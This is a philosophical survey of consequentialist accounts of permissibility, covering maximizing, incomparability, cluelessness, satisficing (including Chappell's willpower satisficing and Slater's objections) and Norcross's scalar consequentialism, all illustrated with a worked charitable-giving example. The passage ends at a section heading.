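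Whether a maximizer may take the right box depends on what the rule ranks. If it ranks actual consequences, you may take the right box, because what you get is not worse than what you pass up, though nothing counts in favor of choosing it. If it ranks prospects, it can forbid taking the right box.

### Permitted steps to a worse place

A series of choices raises a harder problem than a single one. Broome's later chapter adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in wartime France can either stay with his mother, who badly needs him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Suppose neither is better. On the first day a fairly safe route is open, and he stays. On the second day only a more dangerous route is left, and he goes. He doesn't choose the worse of two options on either day, but he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.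 If he had had all three options at once, taking the dangerous route would have been wrong.

Nora could end up with an even worse result through a series of permitted choices. Suppose she has pledged D, and the charity's website repeatedly offers her one smaller pledge that would permanently replace her current one. If the successive pledges are worth 82, 70, 56, 42, 28, 14 and 0, no step loses more than 14 units. With a margin of 15, she may accept all six offers and end up giving nothing, which is plainly worse than where she started.

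Broome once thought that the student does nothing wrong. People's intentions tend to persist, so a student who has decided to stay will probably stay. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But this is weak protection, since the student may reconsider overnight and change his mind.

Chang's view that people can create reasons by committing themselves suggests another reply. If the student commits himself to his mother on the first day, staying may become better than either route, and leaving on the second day would then be wrong. But Broome points out that the student may not commit himself to anything, and Chang herself allows that people can "drift" into a choice. Even someone who has made commitments can face options that he can't rank.

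Wlodek Rabinowicz puts the fault in the student's preferences. The student may prefer staying to the safe route, or the dangerous route to staying, but not both. He must prefer the safe route to the dangerous one, so holding both would make his preferences circular. Broome asks why circular preferences are wrong. The usual answer is that they can lead people, by steps they prefer, to something worse than they started with, but that is what needed explaining.

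The student could instead follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one he has already turned down. Comments on the LessWrong post *Why not subagents* defend this policy as the "Caprice Rule", and note that it requires an agent to think beyond the choice in front of her. Nora would then have to refuse the second smaller pledge, which is worth 26 units less than D. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley similarly argues that people with incomplete preferences can be rational over a series of choices, though he thinks the link between preference and permission must then be subtler than philosophers usually assume.

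A rule that takes past choices into account can also go wrong. Suppose both routes were better than staying, and the student wrongly stayed on the first day. On the second day he ought to take the dangerous route, since it is still better than staying. A strict ban on anything worse than what he has turned down would keep him at home because of his earlier mistake. He wouldn't be in this position if he had always followed the whole policy. Broome thinks more generally that an earlier choice between unrankable options needn't restrict a later one.

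He argues that vagueness handles the puzzle best. On every way of making "better" precise, either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. So the student definitely acts wrongly at least once, although there may be no answer as to which day. Nora must likewise have gone wrong in at least one of her six steps. Vagueness also allows for degrees, so leaving by the dangerous route can be less permissible than leaving by the safe one would have been. This is an advantage, but the problem we have seen remains for anyone looking for moral options, since neither staying nor leaving is definitely permissible.

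Maximalism partly helps anyone who rejects Broome's view. If the student knows what the second day will offer, he can plan to leave by the safe route, stay for good, or stay and then leave by the dangerous route. The third plan is worse than the first, so it is wrong. But on the second day the safe route is no longer available, and maximalism permits the dangerous one. Maximalism never permits an act while a better one is available, but because of gaps in the ranking, it can permit each step of a plan that it forbade at the start.

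### Vague estimates of the long run

So far the gaps have come from what is valuable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) finds many more that come from what people can reasonably believe. He compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. This looks like Nora's choice between E and C, and someone who cares only about doing the most good would seem to have to pay for the nets.

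But saving children's lives has further effects. It might increase the population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly alter the risk of human extinction, and so much depends on that risk that a tiny change could matter more than all the immediate benefits. Bostrom has calculated that reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be at least as valuable as saving a hundred million lives.

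Mogensen thinks it would be false precision to assign exact probabilities to all this. He represents a reasonable person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, each a complete assignment of probabilities that her evidence allows. Under the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. This is the earlier "no alternative is better" test, with "better" meaning "better on every reasonable estimate". If Make-A-Wish does best on at least one function, she may donate to it. Mogensen expects the same result for many other highly rated charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the distant future would be required.

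The maximality rule can permit an act that isn't best on any reasonable estimate. Suppose there are two reasonable estimates, one valuing three donations at 10, 0 and 4 and the other at 0, 10 and 4. The third donation isn't best on either estimate, but neither of the others beats it on both, so it is permitted. A stricter "liberal" rule permits only acts that are best on at least one estimate. Mogensen notes that this rule could exclude Make-A-Wish from a longer list of charities, for example if anyone who feared population growth would do better to fund family planning.

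The maximality rule also faces a version of the student's problem, which Mogensen takes from Adam Elga. Suppose that, as far as you know, the probability of rain could be anything from 10% to 80%. One bet pays you $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Together they guarantee you $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so the rule lets you refuse the first and then refuse the second. One alternative is to judge each act by its lowest expected value. If you plan ahead, this would lead you to accept both bets, but it requires you to be extremely pessimistic.

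Mogensen's conclusion depends on the claim that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to include one that favours Make-A-Wish. He admits that he can't prove this and relies on intuition. He also claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but says he has no decision theory that supports them and takes both the long run and our uncertainty seriously.

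If he is right, E may be permissible for Nora, although C would do twice as much immediate good at the same cost, because she would no longer know that E is worse. Keeping everything might be permissible for the same reason. But if the rule ranks acts by their actual consequences, this changes only what she can find out about which acts are permissible.

A critic can reply that Nora should make the best single estimate she can, however rough, and act on it. Hilary Greaves, whose work Mogensen extends, calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it "may in the end be the correct one" (quoted in Lewis 2023, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*). Nora would then almost certainly have only one permissible act again, and it might not be D.

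## Counting good enough as permissible

Most people who think that Nora may do C would admit that D is better, so neither ties nor gaps in the ranking can explain their view. Satisficing consequentialism permits any act whose consequences are good enough, even if another act would be better. It keeps the same alternatives and ranking but lowers the cut-off for permissibility.

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" in economics in the 1950s for a way of limiting how long one searches. A shopper who buys the first decent coat she finds may do better overall than one who visits every shop in town, so this kind of satisficing is a method of maximizing. Michael Slote went further in a 1984 paper and a 1985 book. He thought that someone could rationally turn down a better option already in front of her, and that a morality that allowed this would be closer to common sense. Richard Yetter Chappell's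 *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) starts from the narrower idea that people may do less than the best when the best would be too demanding.

### Two kinds of cut-off

In 1990 Thomas Hurka distinguished two senses in which an outcome can be good enough. In the absolute sense, it has to reach a fixed level, for example one at which all people, or a reasonable percentage of them, lead reasonably good lives. If n is that level, the rule is:

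An act a in S is permissible if and only if V(a) ≥ n, or no act in S is better than a.

The second clause covers choices in which nothing the agent can do reaches n. In the comparative sense, an outcome is good enough if the agent achieves a reasonable share of the most she could achieve. If m is her best act and k is a fraction such as two thirds, the rule is:

An act a in S is permissible if and only if V(a) ≥ k × V(m).

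Nora's best act, D, is worth 82. If k is 80%, the threshold is 65.6, so she may do C (worth 70) or D. If k is 35%, the threshold is 28.7, so she may also do B (38) or E (30).

The comparative rule makes sense only if V measures improvement over some starting point, which for Nora is keeping everything. Suppose we added 1,000 units to every act to represent the good already in the world. D would be worth 1,082 and A 1,000, so Nora would achieve 92% of the best total by keeping her whole bonus. Hurka avoids this problem by asking for a share of the largest improvement the agent can make.

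The absolute rule again requires Nora to do D. Many people's lives are not reasonably good, and her bonus can't change that, so none of her acts reaches the level. We could instead set n at a fixed amount of good per choice, say 35 units, and Nora could then do B, C or D. But someone with a tenth of her bonus, whose best gift was worth 8.2 units, could never reach 35 and would have to maximize, so the rule would be stricter with the person who had less to give.

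The comparative rule does allow the moral options and supererogatory acts that Vallentyne found missing from maximizing. With the threshold at 80%, Nora has a moral option, and D is supererogatory because it is better than C but not required.

### Worse for no gain

At 35%, though, Nora may also do E, the wasteful gift in the maximizers' simplest argument. The view is just as permissive when acting requires no sacrifice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who could greatly improve an already good situation by pushing a button would have no duty to push it. Someone with two buttons may push the one that does two thirds as much good as the other.

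Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) sharpened the objection. Every version of satisficing he formulated permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one, which he called the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Suppose Nora's bank will send the gift in C unless she intervenes, and she logs in and redirects the money to the worse charity. The result is worth 30, above the line at 28.7, so on these views she has done nothing wrong. Slote might accept this, since he thought that people could reasonably choose less than the best for its own sake. But the verdict is absurd for anyone who shares Chappell's motive, because the better outcome would have come about if she had done nothing.

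Raising the cut-off from 35% to 40%, or 32.8 units, would permit B, C and D and forbid E, which is about what most people think. But this result depends on the numbers we chose. Suppose the worse charity improves a little, so that E does 50 units of good for others and is worth 40. E is now better than B, so no cut-off can permit B and forbid E, although E is still a pointless waste compared with C.

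The trouble comes from a principle that Vallentyne, in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, builds into his definition of consequentialism: if an act is permissible, any more valuable alternative is permissible too. Any view that sets a cut-off on total value obeys this principle. Ordinary opinion about Nora violates it, permitting B because B spares her something and condemning the more valuable E because E spares her nothing that C doesn't.

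A satisficer could say that E is bad but not forbidden, which Julia Driver has called "suberogatory". This is believable for a slightly wasteful gift.

### Shooting Bob

Satisficing is much less believable in the case that Tim Mulgan used against Slote. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. The agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track or by shooting Bob, a bystander, so that his body falls in the way. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), applies a cut-off of 90% to the case. If each life counts equally, the sandbag saves ten lives and the shooting saves a net nine, which is 90% of the best. The satisficer has to say that the agent may shoot Bob even though the sandbag is right beside her.

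Raising the cut-off doesn't help. If there are N people on the trolley, the shooting achieves (N − 1)/N of the best result, which meets a cut-off of k whenever N ≥ 1/(1 − k). It takes 100 people to meet a cut-off of 99%, and two to meet the 35% cut-off that let Nora do B.

Maximizers also permit some killings, such as a surgeon's secret murder of one person to get organs for five. But they can answer that this would be permissible only if it had the best consequences, and that our horror comes from knowing murders almost never do. Slater points out that satisficers can't give this answer, because they permit the shooting even though, by their own ranking, the agent had a better option.

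On Vallentyne's view, Bob's right not to be killed would settle the case. But this answer would not help with E, which violates nobody's rights, and it is not purely consequentialist.

### Strict where it should be lenient

Satisficing can also be extremely demanding, because the cut-off takes no account of who bears the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is someone who could save six people by giving up her own life. Satisficing might not require her to save all six, but it might still require her to die to save four, or three.

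The problem is worst when the agent has only two options. If Nora could only keep everything or do D, A would be worth 0 and D would be worth 82, so the comparative rule would require D whatever share above zero it set. Similarly, if someone can save two strangers by dying, dying is worth one net life and refusing is worth nothing, so refusing falls short of 80%, 35% and even 1%. Portmore's man must also let himself be killed for his blood, because one extra utile is all the improvement available. People cite these cases most often when they complain that maximizing demands too much, and in them the comparative rule permits exactly what maximizing permits.

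Nora has to give up less when she has several options. At 80% she must do at least C with each of her ten bonuses, so she loses 100 units instead of 180. At 35% she can do B each time and lose only 20, but that is because small gifts happen to do a lot of good.

### From outcomes to effort

These failures suggest adding conditions on when a worse outcome is acceptable. John Turri argued in 2005 that it should be acceptable only when there is a good reason for it. In 2010, Jason Rogers proposed a version that keeps a cut-off on value and adds conditions to exclude gratuitous prevention. Chappell calls these additions "epicycles" and wants something more elegant, which is a fair preference but doesn't refute the proposals.

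The most obvious good reason is personal sacrifice. We could say that an act is permissible if and only if it is good enough and any better act would require a greater sacrifice from the agent. With the threshold at 35%, this permits Nora to choose B, C or D, and it rules out E however much the worse charity improves, so long as C remains better. But suppose that pushing the sandbag would sprain the agent's wrist and shooting Bob would not. Pushing the sandbag then requires a greater sacrifice, so shooting Bob is permissible again. Bradley also rejected versions that make room for personal sacrifice, and Slater agrees that the one version that avoided the objection about gratuitous prevention permits self-interested acts that are plainly wrong.

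Chappell drops the cut-off on value altogether. He puts a ceiling on how much morality can ask, and requires people to do the most good they can beneath it. If they choose to go above the ceiling, they must still do the most good they can for the burden they take on. He measures the burden in willpower, the mental effort of getting oneself to act. Write W(a) for the willpower that act a takes and X for the ceiling. His rule is then:

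An act a in S is permissible if and only if no act b in S satisfies both V(b) > V(a) and either W(b) ≤ X or W(b) ≤ W(a).

Suppose Nora needs no willpower for A, 1 unit for B, 4 for C, 9 for D and 4 for E.

| Ceiling X | Permissible acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D |
| 4 | C, D |
| 9 | D |

E is wrong at every ceiling because C does more good for the same effort. Redirecting the bank transfer is also wrong, since leaving it alone takes no effort. With a ceiling of 1, the rule matches ordinary opinion about all five acts.

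Chappell gives three reasons for counting willpower rather than welfare. First, he compares a person who must decide to give away a large part of her savings with one who set up the same payment while sleepwalking and has grown used to the idea in a dream. Both would lose the same money, but asking the second to let the payment go through seems to ask less of her. Second, he notes that taking up exercise can feel burdensome even to someone who would be better off both during the exercise and afterwards. Third, he answers Sobel, who asked why Joe's lost kidney should count as a demand when Sally's death doesn't. Chappell replies that a lenient morality may be worse for the poor, but it doesn't require them to do difficult things. Counting willpower makes better sense of the word "demand" than counting welfare does. It is less clear that it answers Sobel's further question of why demands in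 this sense should matter more than a death.

Counting only willpower has some odd results, which Chappell mostly accepts. In one of his cases, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, and he can save either his best friend or five strangers. He knows he will be devastated for life if his friend dies, but right now he could let that happen without a struggle. Chappell says Adam must save the five, assuming impartial morality is right to prefer that. Saints who find giving easy must also give more, though Chappell doesn't think this is much of a burden for them.

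Another objection, which he considers the most serious, is that the rule makes it wrong for almost anyone to train for a marathon or learn the violin, because they could use the same willpower to do more good. He tentatively replies that people would find it very hard to give up such projects for life, and that the difficulty of a whole policy affects how much effort each choice under it takes. But anyone who could easily give them up would have to, which he accepts because other people's lives matter more than hobbies.

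### Slater's recipe

Slater objected in an earlier article that Chappell's theory requires supererogatory acts to be efficient, which ordinary morality doesn't. It seems fine to take your mother to your favourite restaurant when you could have stayed at home, even if going to hers would have produced slightly more happiness. On Chappell's view this is wrong, because going to hers would have taken no more effort. Slater allows that a defender could call it a very minor wrong.

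Slater returns to Bob in his 2023 article. Suppose shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the sandbag. If both acts lie above the ceiling, no better act is as easy as the shooting, so the shooting is permissible. Chappell can reply that the ceiling must be higher, since we would blame anyone who wouldn't make the effort to push a sandbag. Slater agrees, so he looks for a case in which doing nothing is clearly permissible.

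He adapts a case from Joe Horton, in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, and either rescue would crush your arms. Most people think you may do nothing, but that if you give up your arms you must save both. Chappell's rule gives the same result, since saving both takes no more effort than saving one. Now suppose the second child has a cold that you would catch, which makes saving both very slightly harder to face. The rule then permits you to lose your arms saving the first child and leave the second to die, even though Chappell himself says it is never permissible to do just a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount.

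The recipe works for Nora too. Suppose the worse charity's leaflet is on her kitchen table, so that the improved E, worth 40, takes 3 units of willpower while C still takes 4. With a ceiling of 1, she may do E.

Suppose three acts can be ordered so that each is both better and harder than the one before. If Chappell's rule permits the worst act, it also permits the middle one, whatever that act is. The middle act must be above the effort ceiling, because otherwise it would rule out the worst. The best act is harder still, so it is also above the ceiling and can't rule out the middle one.

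Slater tries several amendments on Chappell's behalf. One requires anyone who goes above the ceiling to do the most good possible at roughly the same level of effort. Suppose that £50 saves a child, £100 saves two, and each pound in between buys a small extra benefit. If £50 to £99 all feel like the same effort but £100 feels like more, a donor who was going to give £50 must give £99 but needn't give £100. We could apply the requirement again from £99, but then she may have to keep giving a little more until she reaches the enormous sacrifices that satisficing was supposed to avoid.

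Another amendment forbids an act only if it does significantly less good than another act of similar difficulty. If "significantly" means by a large proportion, Bob's death no longer counts as significant when the trolley carries enough people. If one life is always significant, a person who gives a few hundred pounds must keep giving a few more pounds whenever that would save someone, even though her neighbour acts permissibly by doing the minimum.

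The most promising amendment divides the extra good of an alternative by the extra effort it takes, and requires the alternative if the ratio is high enough. This handles the child with the cold. In Slater's counterexample, an agent can reach the sandbag or the gun only by a path on which she will lose her legs, so she is permitted to stay where she is. She hates Bob so much that taking the path to the sandbag would be agonizing. Her hatred increases the extra effort of choosing the sandbag over the gun, which lowers the ratio, so under the amendment she may shoot him.

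Chappell's treatment of malice doesn't seem to help here. He holds that wanting to harm people for its own sake is incompatible with adequate moral concern, so the ceiling rises to cover the effort of resisting the desire. But she could resist by staying put. If the ceiling rises only enough to cover that, she may still take the path to the gun. If it rises enough to cover the path to the sandbag, she has to give up her legs, though a person without the grudge wouldn't have to.

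Slater also considers measuring the effort a typical person would need. That would protect Bob, but Slater thinks it abandons the reason for counting effort, which was that demands fall on a particular person's will. It would also be harsh on people who find ordinary acts unusually hard through no fault of their own.

Defenders can say that people with such hatreds and such options are too rare to test a theory. This reply is reasonable for the gun case but weaker for the child with the cold or Nora's leaflet, because people often do the slightly easier thing when they could do something far better.

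### What could fix the line

Even where satisficing gives believable answers, its defenders have to explain why the threshold is where it is. C is worth just over 85% of D, so Nora may do it if k is 85% and acts wrongly if k is 86%. Nothing about her or the charities explains why k should be one rather than the other. Some philosophers think that every threshold below the best act is arbitrary in this way, and conclude that consequentialists should stop drawing a line between permissible and wrong acts.

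One cut-off below the best act does look natural. In 2009, Dale Jamieson and Robert Elliot proposed a "progressive consequentialism" that asks whether people make the world a better place. They offered it as an alternative to satisficing, but it can serve as a satisficing cut-off just above zero. Nora could then do anything except keep the whole bonus. This cut-off is principled, but it permits E and would also permit her to give only a penny.

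Chappell's answer is to derive the ceiling from a borrowed theory of blame, on which people deserve blame when they act with too little concern for others. X is the effort that a particular person must be willing to make, at a particular time, to count as adequately concerned. It is therefore higher for a selfish person, who has to overcome more, and it falls if she becomes kinder. This is the best answer available to a satisficer, because people already distinguish between blaming someone and not blaming her. But the theory of blame still needs a standard for adequate concern. Chappell assumes that it can provide one, and he also allows our judgements about the right ceiling to influence that standard. To that extent, the standard doesn't independently support the ceiling.

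Even a well-placed threshold for "good enough" may not make morality less demanding. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, imagines an onerous law that nobody enforces and everyone thinks useless. The law requires a lot, but this hardly matters, because nobody has much reason to obey it. He concludes that a moral theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. Satisficers and maximizers both rank D above C by 12 units. If those 12 units give Nora most reason to do D, she has that reason whether or not anyone calls C permissible.

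A satisficer can avoid this objection by denying that moral reasons always override other reasons, but, as Case says, so can a maximizer. Chappell doesn't try to avoid it, since he thinks maximizing is the right account of what people have most reason to do and offers his ceiling only as an account of what is permissible. If Case is right about demands, Chappell's theory is as demanding for Nora as the maximizing rule.

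## Ranking acts without calling any wrong

Maximizers and satisficers disagree about where the line between permissible and wrong acts falls. Scalar consequentialists think there is no such line, and that acts are only morally better or worse than one another, by smaller or larger amounts. Slote discussed the idea in his 1985 book under the name "scalar morality", but its main defender is Alastair Norcross. Nojoumian (2024), in *Alastair Norcross, Morality by Degrees*, traces Norcross's arguments for it back to 1988.

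In the giving example, D is better than C by 12 units, C better than B by 32, B better than E by 8, and E better than A by 30. Nora has a moral reason to choose any act over a worse one, and the reason is stronger when the gap is wider. Norcross, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, holds that there are no other moral facts about her choice.

The scalar view doesn't imply that all five of Nora's acts are permissible, because it leaves "permissible" out of fundamental moral theory, along with "wrong" and "required." It ranks her acts without sorting them into permissible and impermissible, so there is no set of permissible acts to count.

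### Smith, Jones and the ten percent line

Norcross begins with the idea that wrongness should come in degrees because the goodness of consequences does. Rob Lawlor replies that an all-or-nothing property can depend on one that comes in degrees. For example, someone either wins a long jump competition or doesn't, though winning depends on the length of the jump. Norcross accepts that we care a great deal about the gap between first and second place in a race, but points out that we also give medals to the top three and could just as easily honour all three equally. Such lines are conventions, and he thinks a line between right and wrong amounts of giving would be one too.

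He also argues that any such line would have an importance no consequentialist can give it. Suppose people with a certain income must give at least 10% of it to charity. Smith is hesitating between 9% and 10%, and Jones, who earns the same, between 11% and 12%. If you persuade Smith to give more, he acts rightly instead of wrongly, whereas Jones acts rightly either way. But the extra money does the same good whoever gives it, so a utilitarian would put as much effort into persuading one as the other.

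Now suppose that Smith and Jones must each give $10,000. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. Persuading Jones to give the larger amount would raise one dollar more, but only Smith would reach $10,000. If reaching it mattered, that should outweigh one dollar, but no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith.

The argument also works against maximizers. Suppose a friend has time to persuade either Nora to choose D instead of C or a colleague with an identical bonus to choose B instead of A. Under maximizing consequentialism, only D is permissible, so persuading Nora would replace a wrong act with a permissible one, while persuading the colleague would replace one wrong act with another. But persuading the colleague would be worth 38 units and persuading Nora only 12, so a consequentialist would talk to the colleague.

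Norcross doesn't think finding a non-arbitrary line would help. We can draw one between good and bad worlds by asking whether the experiences in them add up to more or less than zero. He imagines two amoral gods. Bart will create a world worth either +1 or −1, and Lisa one worth either +1 or a billion. Each will toss a coin to decide unless you persuade them, and you can talk to only one. Only Bart might create a bad world, but it is clearly more important to talk to Lisa.

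Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, answers that such cases show only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility, which is compatible with some acts being permissible and others not. Lang (2013), in *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?*, thinks the argument proves too much. In his case, Zeus can get Jones to give 20% and Smith nothing, or get each of them to give 10%. The total is the same, so Zeus is indifferent. But Jones would do better to give 20% than 10%, and Smith would do better to give 10% than nothing, and Zeus ignores this too. If his indifference shows that rightness is unimportant, it seems to show the same about betterness, which is the only evaluation of acts the scalar view keeps.

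Tobia, in *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, replies that a fact can matter to utilitarians without settling a particular decision. This seems right about Zeus. Jones's giving 20% instead of 10% exactly makes up for Smith's giving nothing, whereas a concern for rightness would have favoured the outcome in which both men act rightly. Norcross therefore shows that consequentialists give the line between right and wrong no weight when they decide what to promote, but Lawlor's reply still stands. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, adds that whether someone's act is wrong may matter to her even if it doesn't matter to her advisers.

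### Lines at the top, at the bottom and in between

Norcross thinks the maximizer's threshold is as arbitrary as the satisficer's. Chappell illustrates the problem with a mirror image of maximizing, which Slote also mentions, on which only the worst available act is wrong. That view is silly, but a maximizer needs to explain why the line between right and wrong falls just below the best act and not just above the worst. If "wrong" only means "not the best", the explanation is easy, but then the maximizer doesn't disagree with the scalar view.

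Norcross denies that "right" means "what we have most moral reason to do". If it did, people who believe in supererogatory acts would be confused about what the word means, which he finds highly implausible.

McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, defends a line between right and wrong that falls below the best act. He says the line can be blurred without being arbitrary. A moderately affluent person who gives away half her income clearly does nothing wrong, and one who gives a pittance clearly does. We should not expect careful reflection to place the line at exactly 8% or 10%, and a theory that gave an exact figure would look suspicious.

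McElwee also complains that Norcross makes his opponents look cruder than they are by saying that for them "a moral miss is as good as a mile". Satisficers can rank every act and measure the gaps, just as Norcross does, and must do so to leave room for supererogatory acts. Scalar consequentialists differ only in claiming that a moral theory should not also draw a line between right and wrong. The appeal of a detailed ranking is therefore no reason to accept the scalar view, since its rivals can include one too.

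### A standard that depends on who is talking

In *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) allows people to keep using the words "right", "wrong" and "permissible", and offers an account of how they use them. According to the chapter *Contextualism*, to call an act right is roughly to say that it is at least as good as "the appropriate alternative", and to call it good is to say that it is better than that alternative. Like "here" or "tomorrow", "appropriate" picks out different things depending on the circumstances in which someone speaks.

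We need a standard of this kind to call an act good, because ranking Nora's alternatives doesn't divide them into good and bad ones. Norcross (1997) had already argued in *Good and bad actions* that the most natural consequentialist account of good acts fails. He also said that, strictly speaking, a consequentialist can't judge an act better or worse than someone else's act, or than the same person's act at another time. Nora's C is worse than her D, but the ranking doesn't compare C with her brother's gift.

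The account gives a different set of permissible acts for each standard that a conversation might supply:

| Appropriate alternative | Acts that speakers can truly call permissible |
|---|---|
| A: keep everything | A, B, C, D, E |
| E: give as much as C to a worse charity | B, C, D, E |
| B: give a little | B, C, D |
| C: give much | C, D |
| D: give nearly all | D |

Suppose Nora's colleagues usually give a little, so that B is the standard when they talk. Then "Nora may do C" is true when one of them says it, but false when someone says it at a meeting of people who give away nearly everything. So "permissible" stands for nothing in the fundamental theory, and in ordinary talk it stands for a set of one to five acts, depending on the standard in that conversation.

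Within a single conversation, the standard acts as a cut-off on total value, so, like the satisficer's cut-off, it can't permit B while forbidding the improved version of E. Norcross could say that the standard shifts as soon as someone mentions that C costs no more than E. But if it shifts to C, B is no longer permissible either.

He expects the standard in most conversations to reflect difficulty, risk and self-sacrifice. In one of his examples, someone can save up to ten people from a burning building, but only by taking very great risks. Committed maximizers discussing the case might set the standard at saving all ten, while most people would set it lower.

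McElwee doesn't think the maximizers' standard would make their verdict true, even when they talk among themselves. They would be wrong about how much morality requires, as a group of libertarians might be wrong about how little it requires. He also asks why difficulty, risk and sacrifice should matter only in setting the standard for a conversation. If they can set that standard, satisficers can use them to draw a line that isn't arbitrary, which Norcross said nobody could do.

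Neil Sinhababu, another scalar consequentialist, thinks rightness itself comes in degrees and that the standard for simply calling an act "right" depends on which options people have in mind. If Toby gives 40% of his income to charity, we would say he does the right thing. But if we have in mind that he could give 50% by giving up some trivial comforts, Sinhababu thinks we are somewhat tempted to say that only giving 50% is right. McElwee feels no such temptation, and thinks people ordinarily regard both gifts as permissible and the larger one as better, whether or not anyone has mentioned the larger one. He also worries that people who accepted Sinhababu's view would have an incentive to keep better options out of mind so that less was required of them.

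Another problem is that Norcross defines duties with the same formula as permissible acts. If B is the standard, then B, C and D all pass, since each is at least as good as B, and Nora can't have a duty to do all three. The formula may describe what she is permitted to do, but her duty must be something else, perhaps to do one of the three.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it hard to specify either the context or the appropriate alternative. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers a related worry about his account of harm, which also compares an act with an appropriate alternative. He says that his critic's own account also requires speakers to know the relevant alternative, and differs only in that the conversation doesn't determine it. This is a fair reply to the complaint that speakers need too much information,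 but it doesn't answer McElwee's complaint that the conversation is the wrong thing to determine the alternative.

### Guidance without orders

A common objection is that a moral theory should guide action, which it can't do unless it tells people what they ought to do. Norcross denies that guidance requires an "ought". If cauliflower is better for him than pizza, he has a reason to choose it, and a stronger reason if it is much better. Moral reasons can guide people in the same way. Someone who cares about doing the best she can will also feel guilty when she doesn't, even if the theory never calls her act wrong.

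McElwee agrees with him here. He compares the scalar view to a consumer magazine that ranks every car. A reader who can't afford the best car will find it more useful than a magazine that names only the best one. If Nora is not going to do D, she can still learn from the ranking that C is next best and that B is much worse.

Lawlor accepts that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent, but thinks it can't tell people what they have conclusive reason to do. He uses Tim Mulgan's case of Achilles, who is locked in a room with a keypad. When Achilles enters a number, the door will open and that many people will escape poverty, without any loss to him. A maximizer can tell him that he has a conclusive reason to enter the total number of poor people, but a scalar consequentialist can say only that this would be best.

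Tobia responds with a scalar theory that does make demands, one against each act that is worse than some alternative. Nora would face four: not to do C when D is available, not to do B when C or D is available, and so on down to A. If she does C, she breaks one demand and meets three, which seems to fit the thought that she has done quite well but not as well as she could.

But if Nora keeps everything, she also breaks one demand and meets three, since she doesn't do C, B or E. Tobia could avoid this by counting a separate demand for each better alternative, so that C would break one and A would break four. However, only D would then break no demands, and if an act that breaks a moral demand isn't permissible, this brings back the maximizing verdict that Nora may do only D.

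### Atrocities

People want a stronger condemnation of a massacre than that it was a poor choice. Norcross would say that it was far worse than other things the killers could have done, and that this counts against it as strongly as wrongness could. On his account of how people ordinarily use the word, they can also truly call it "wrong" in almost any conversation.

Norcross thinks we attach too much importance to calling acts right or wrong, partly because of the examples we use. Helping an old lady across the road is so much better than mugging her that we can comfortably call one act right and the other wrong. The same habit then makes us assume that, in a choice between helping her and giving blood, one act must be wrong. He thinks we also tend to see morality as a set of commands. He allows that it may be useful for people to go on thinking this way, but says that only extensive empirical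 research could settle whether it is.

McElwee thinks the scalar view still lacks the force of "must". In his view, saying that the killers must not do this is a claim about how people should feel as well as about which acts are better. It means, at least in part, that anger at them and guilt on their part would be warranted. He doubts that people could give up such feelings, or that the results would be good if they tried. *Degrees and Demands*, a paper on Norcross's book, takes a position in between, arguing that morality does make demands but sometimes in degrees.

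The complaint about force is more serious than the one about guidance. Scalar consequentialists can describe in detail how bad a massacre was, but they describe Nora's choice of C over D in the same terms, so the two acts differ only in degree. Norcross can reply that the degree is what matters. But most people think the killers did something different in kind from Nora, who gave much and could have given more.

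### Whether the demands go away

Norcross thinks that the scalar view can't be too demanding because it makes no demands. On this view, the critics of maximizing are right that Nora isn't required to give up 18 units, but wrong that she would go beyond her duty by doing D, since she has no duty. Norcross suggests that when people call an act supererogatory, they are noticing that it is considerably better than what we would expect of a reasonably decent person. McElwee objects that the critics wanted a morality with limited demands, and that a morality with no demands is at least as hard to believe as one with extreme demands.

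Case, who measures the demandingness of a theory by what it gives people most reason to do, doubts that the demands have gone. He turns Norcross's reply about atrocities against him:

1. The scalar view gives people as much reason to avoid murdering for profit as maximizing does.
2. Maximizing gives them a decisive reason to avoid it.
3. So the scalar view gives them a decisive reason to avoid it.
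4. It gives them the same reason to donate all their disposable income to famine relief.
5. So it gives them a decisive reason to donate it all.

The fourth step is doubtful as a general claim. A murder would do far more harm than Nora would do by choosing C over D, so a decisive reason against murder doesn't guarantee a decisive reason to give the last 12 units' worth. The step is more convincing if the donations would save as many lives as the murder would take, which is possible in famine relief. Norcross could reply that a moral theory can't settle how much weight people should give to moral reasons compared with other reasons, but maximizers could say the same.

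Someone might say that maximizing demands more because it justifies guilt and blame when people fall short. Case replies by imagining two theories on which Sam has the same amount of reason to do something, and which differ only on whether blame is fitting if he doesn't. He finds it unclear that either is more demanding. This won't persuade people who think a demand is simply something others can justifiably reproach you for ignoring.

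### Several senses of "ought"

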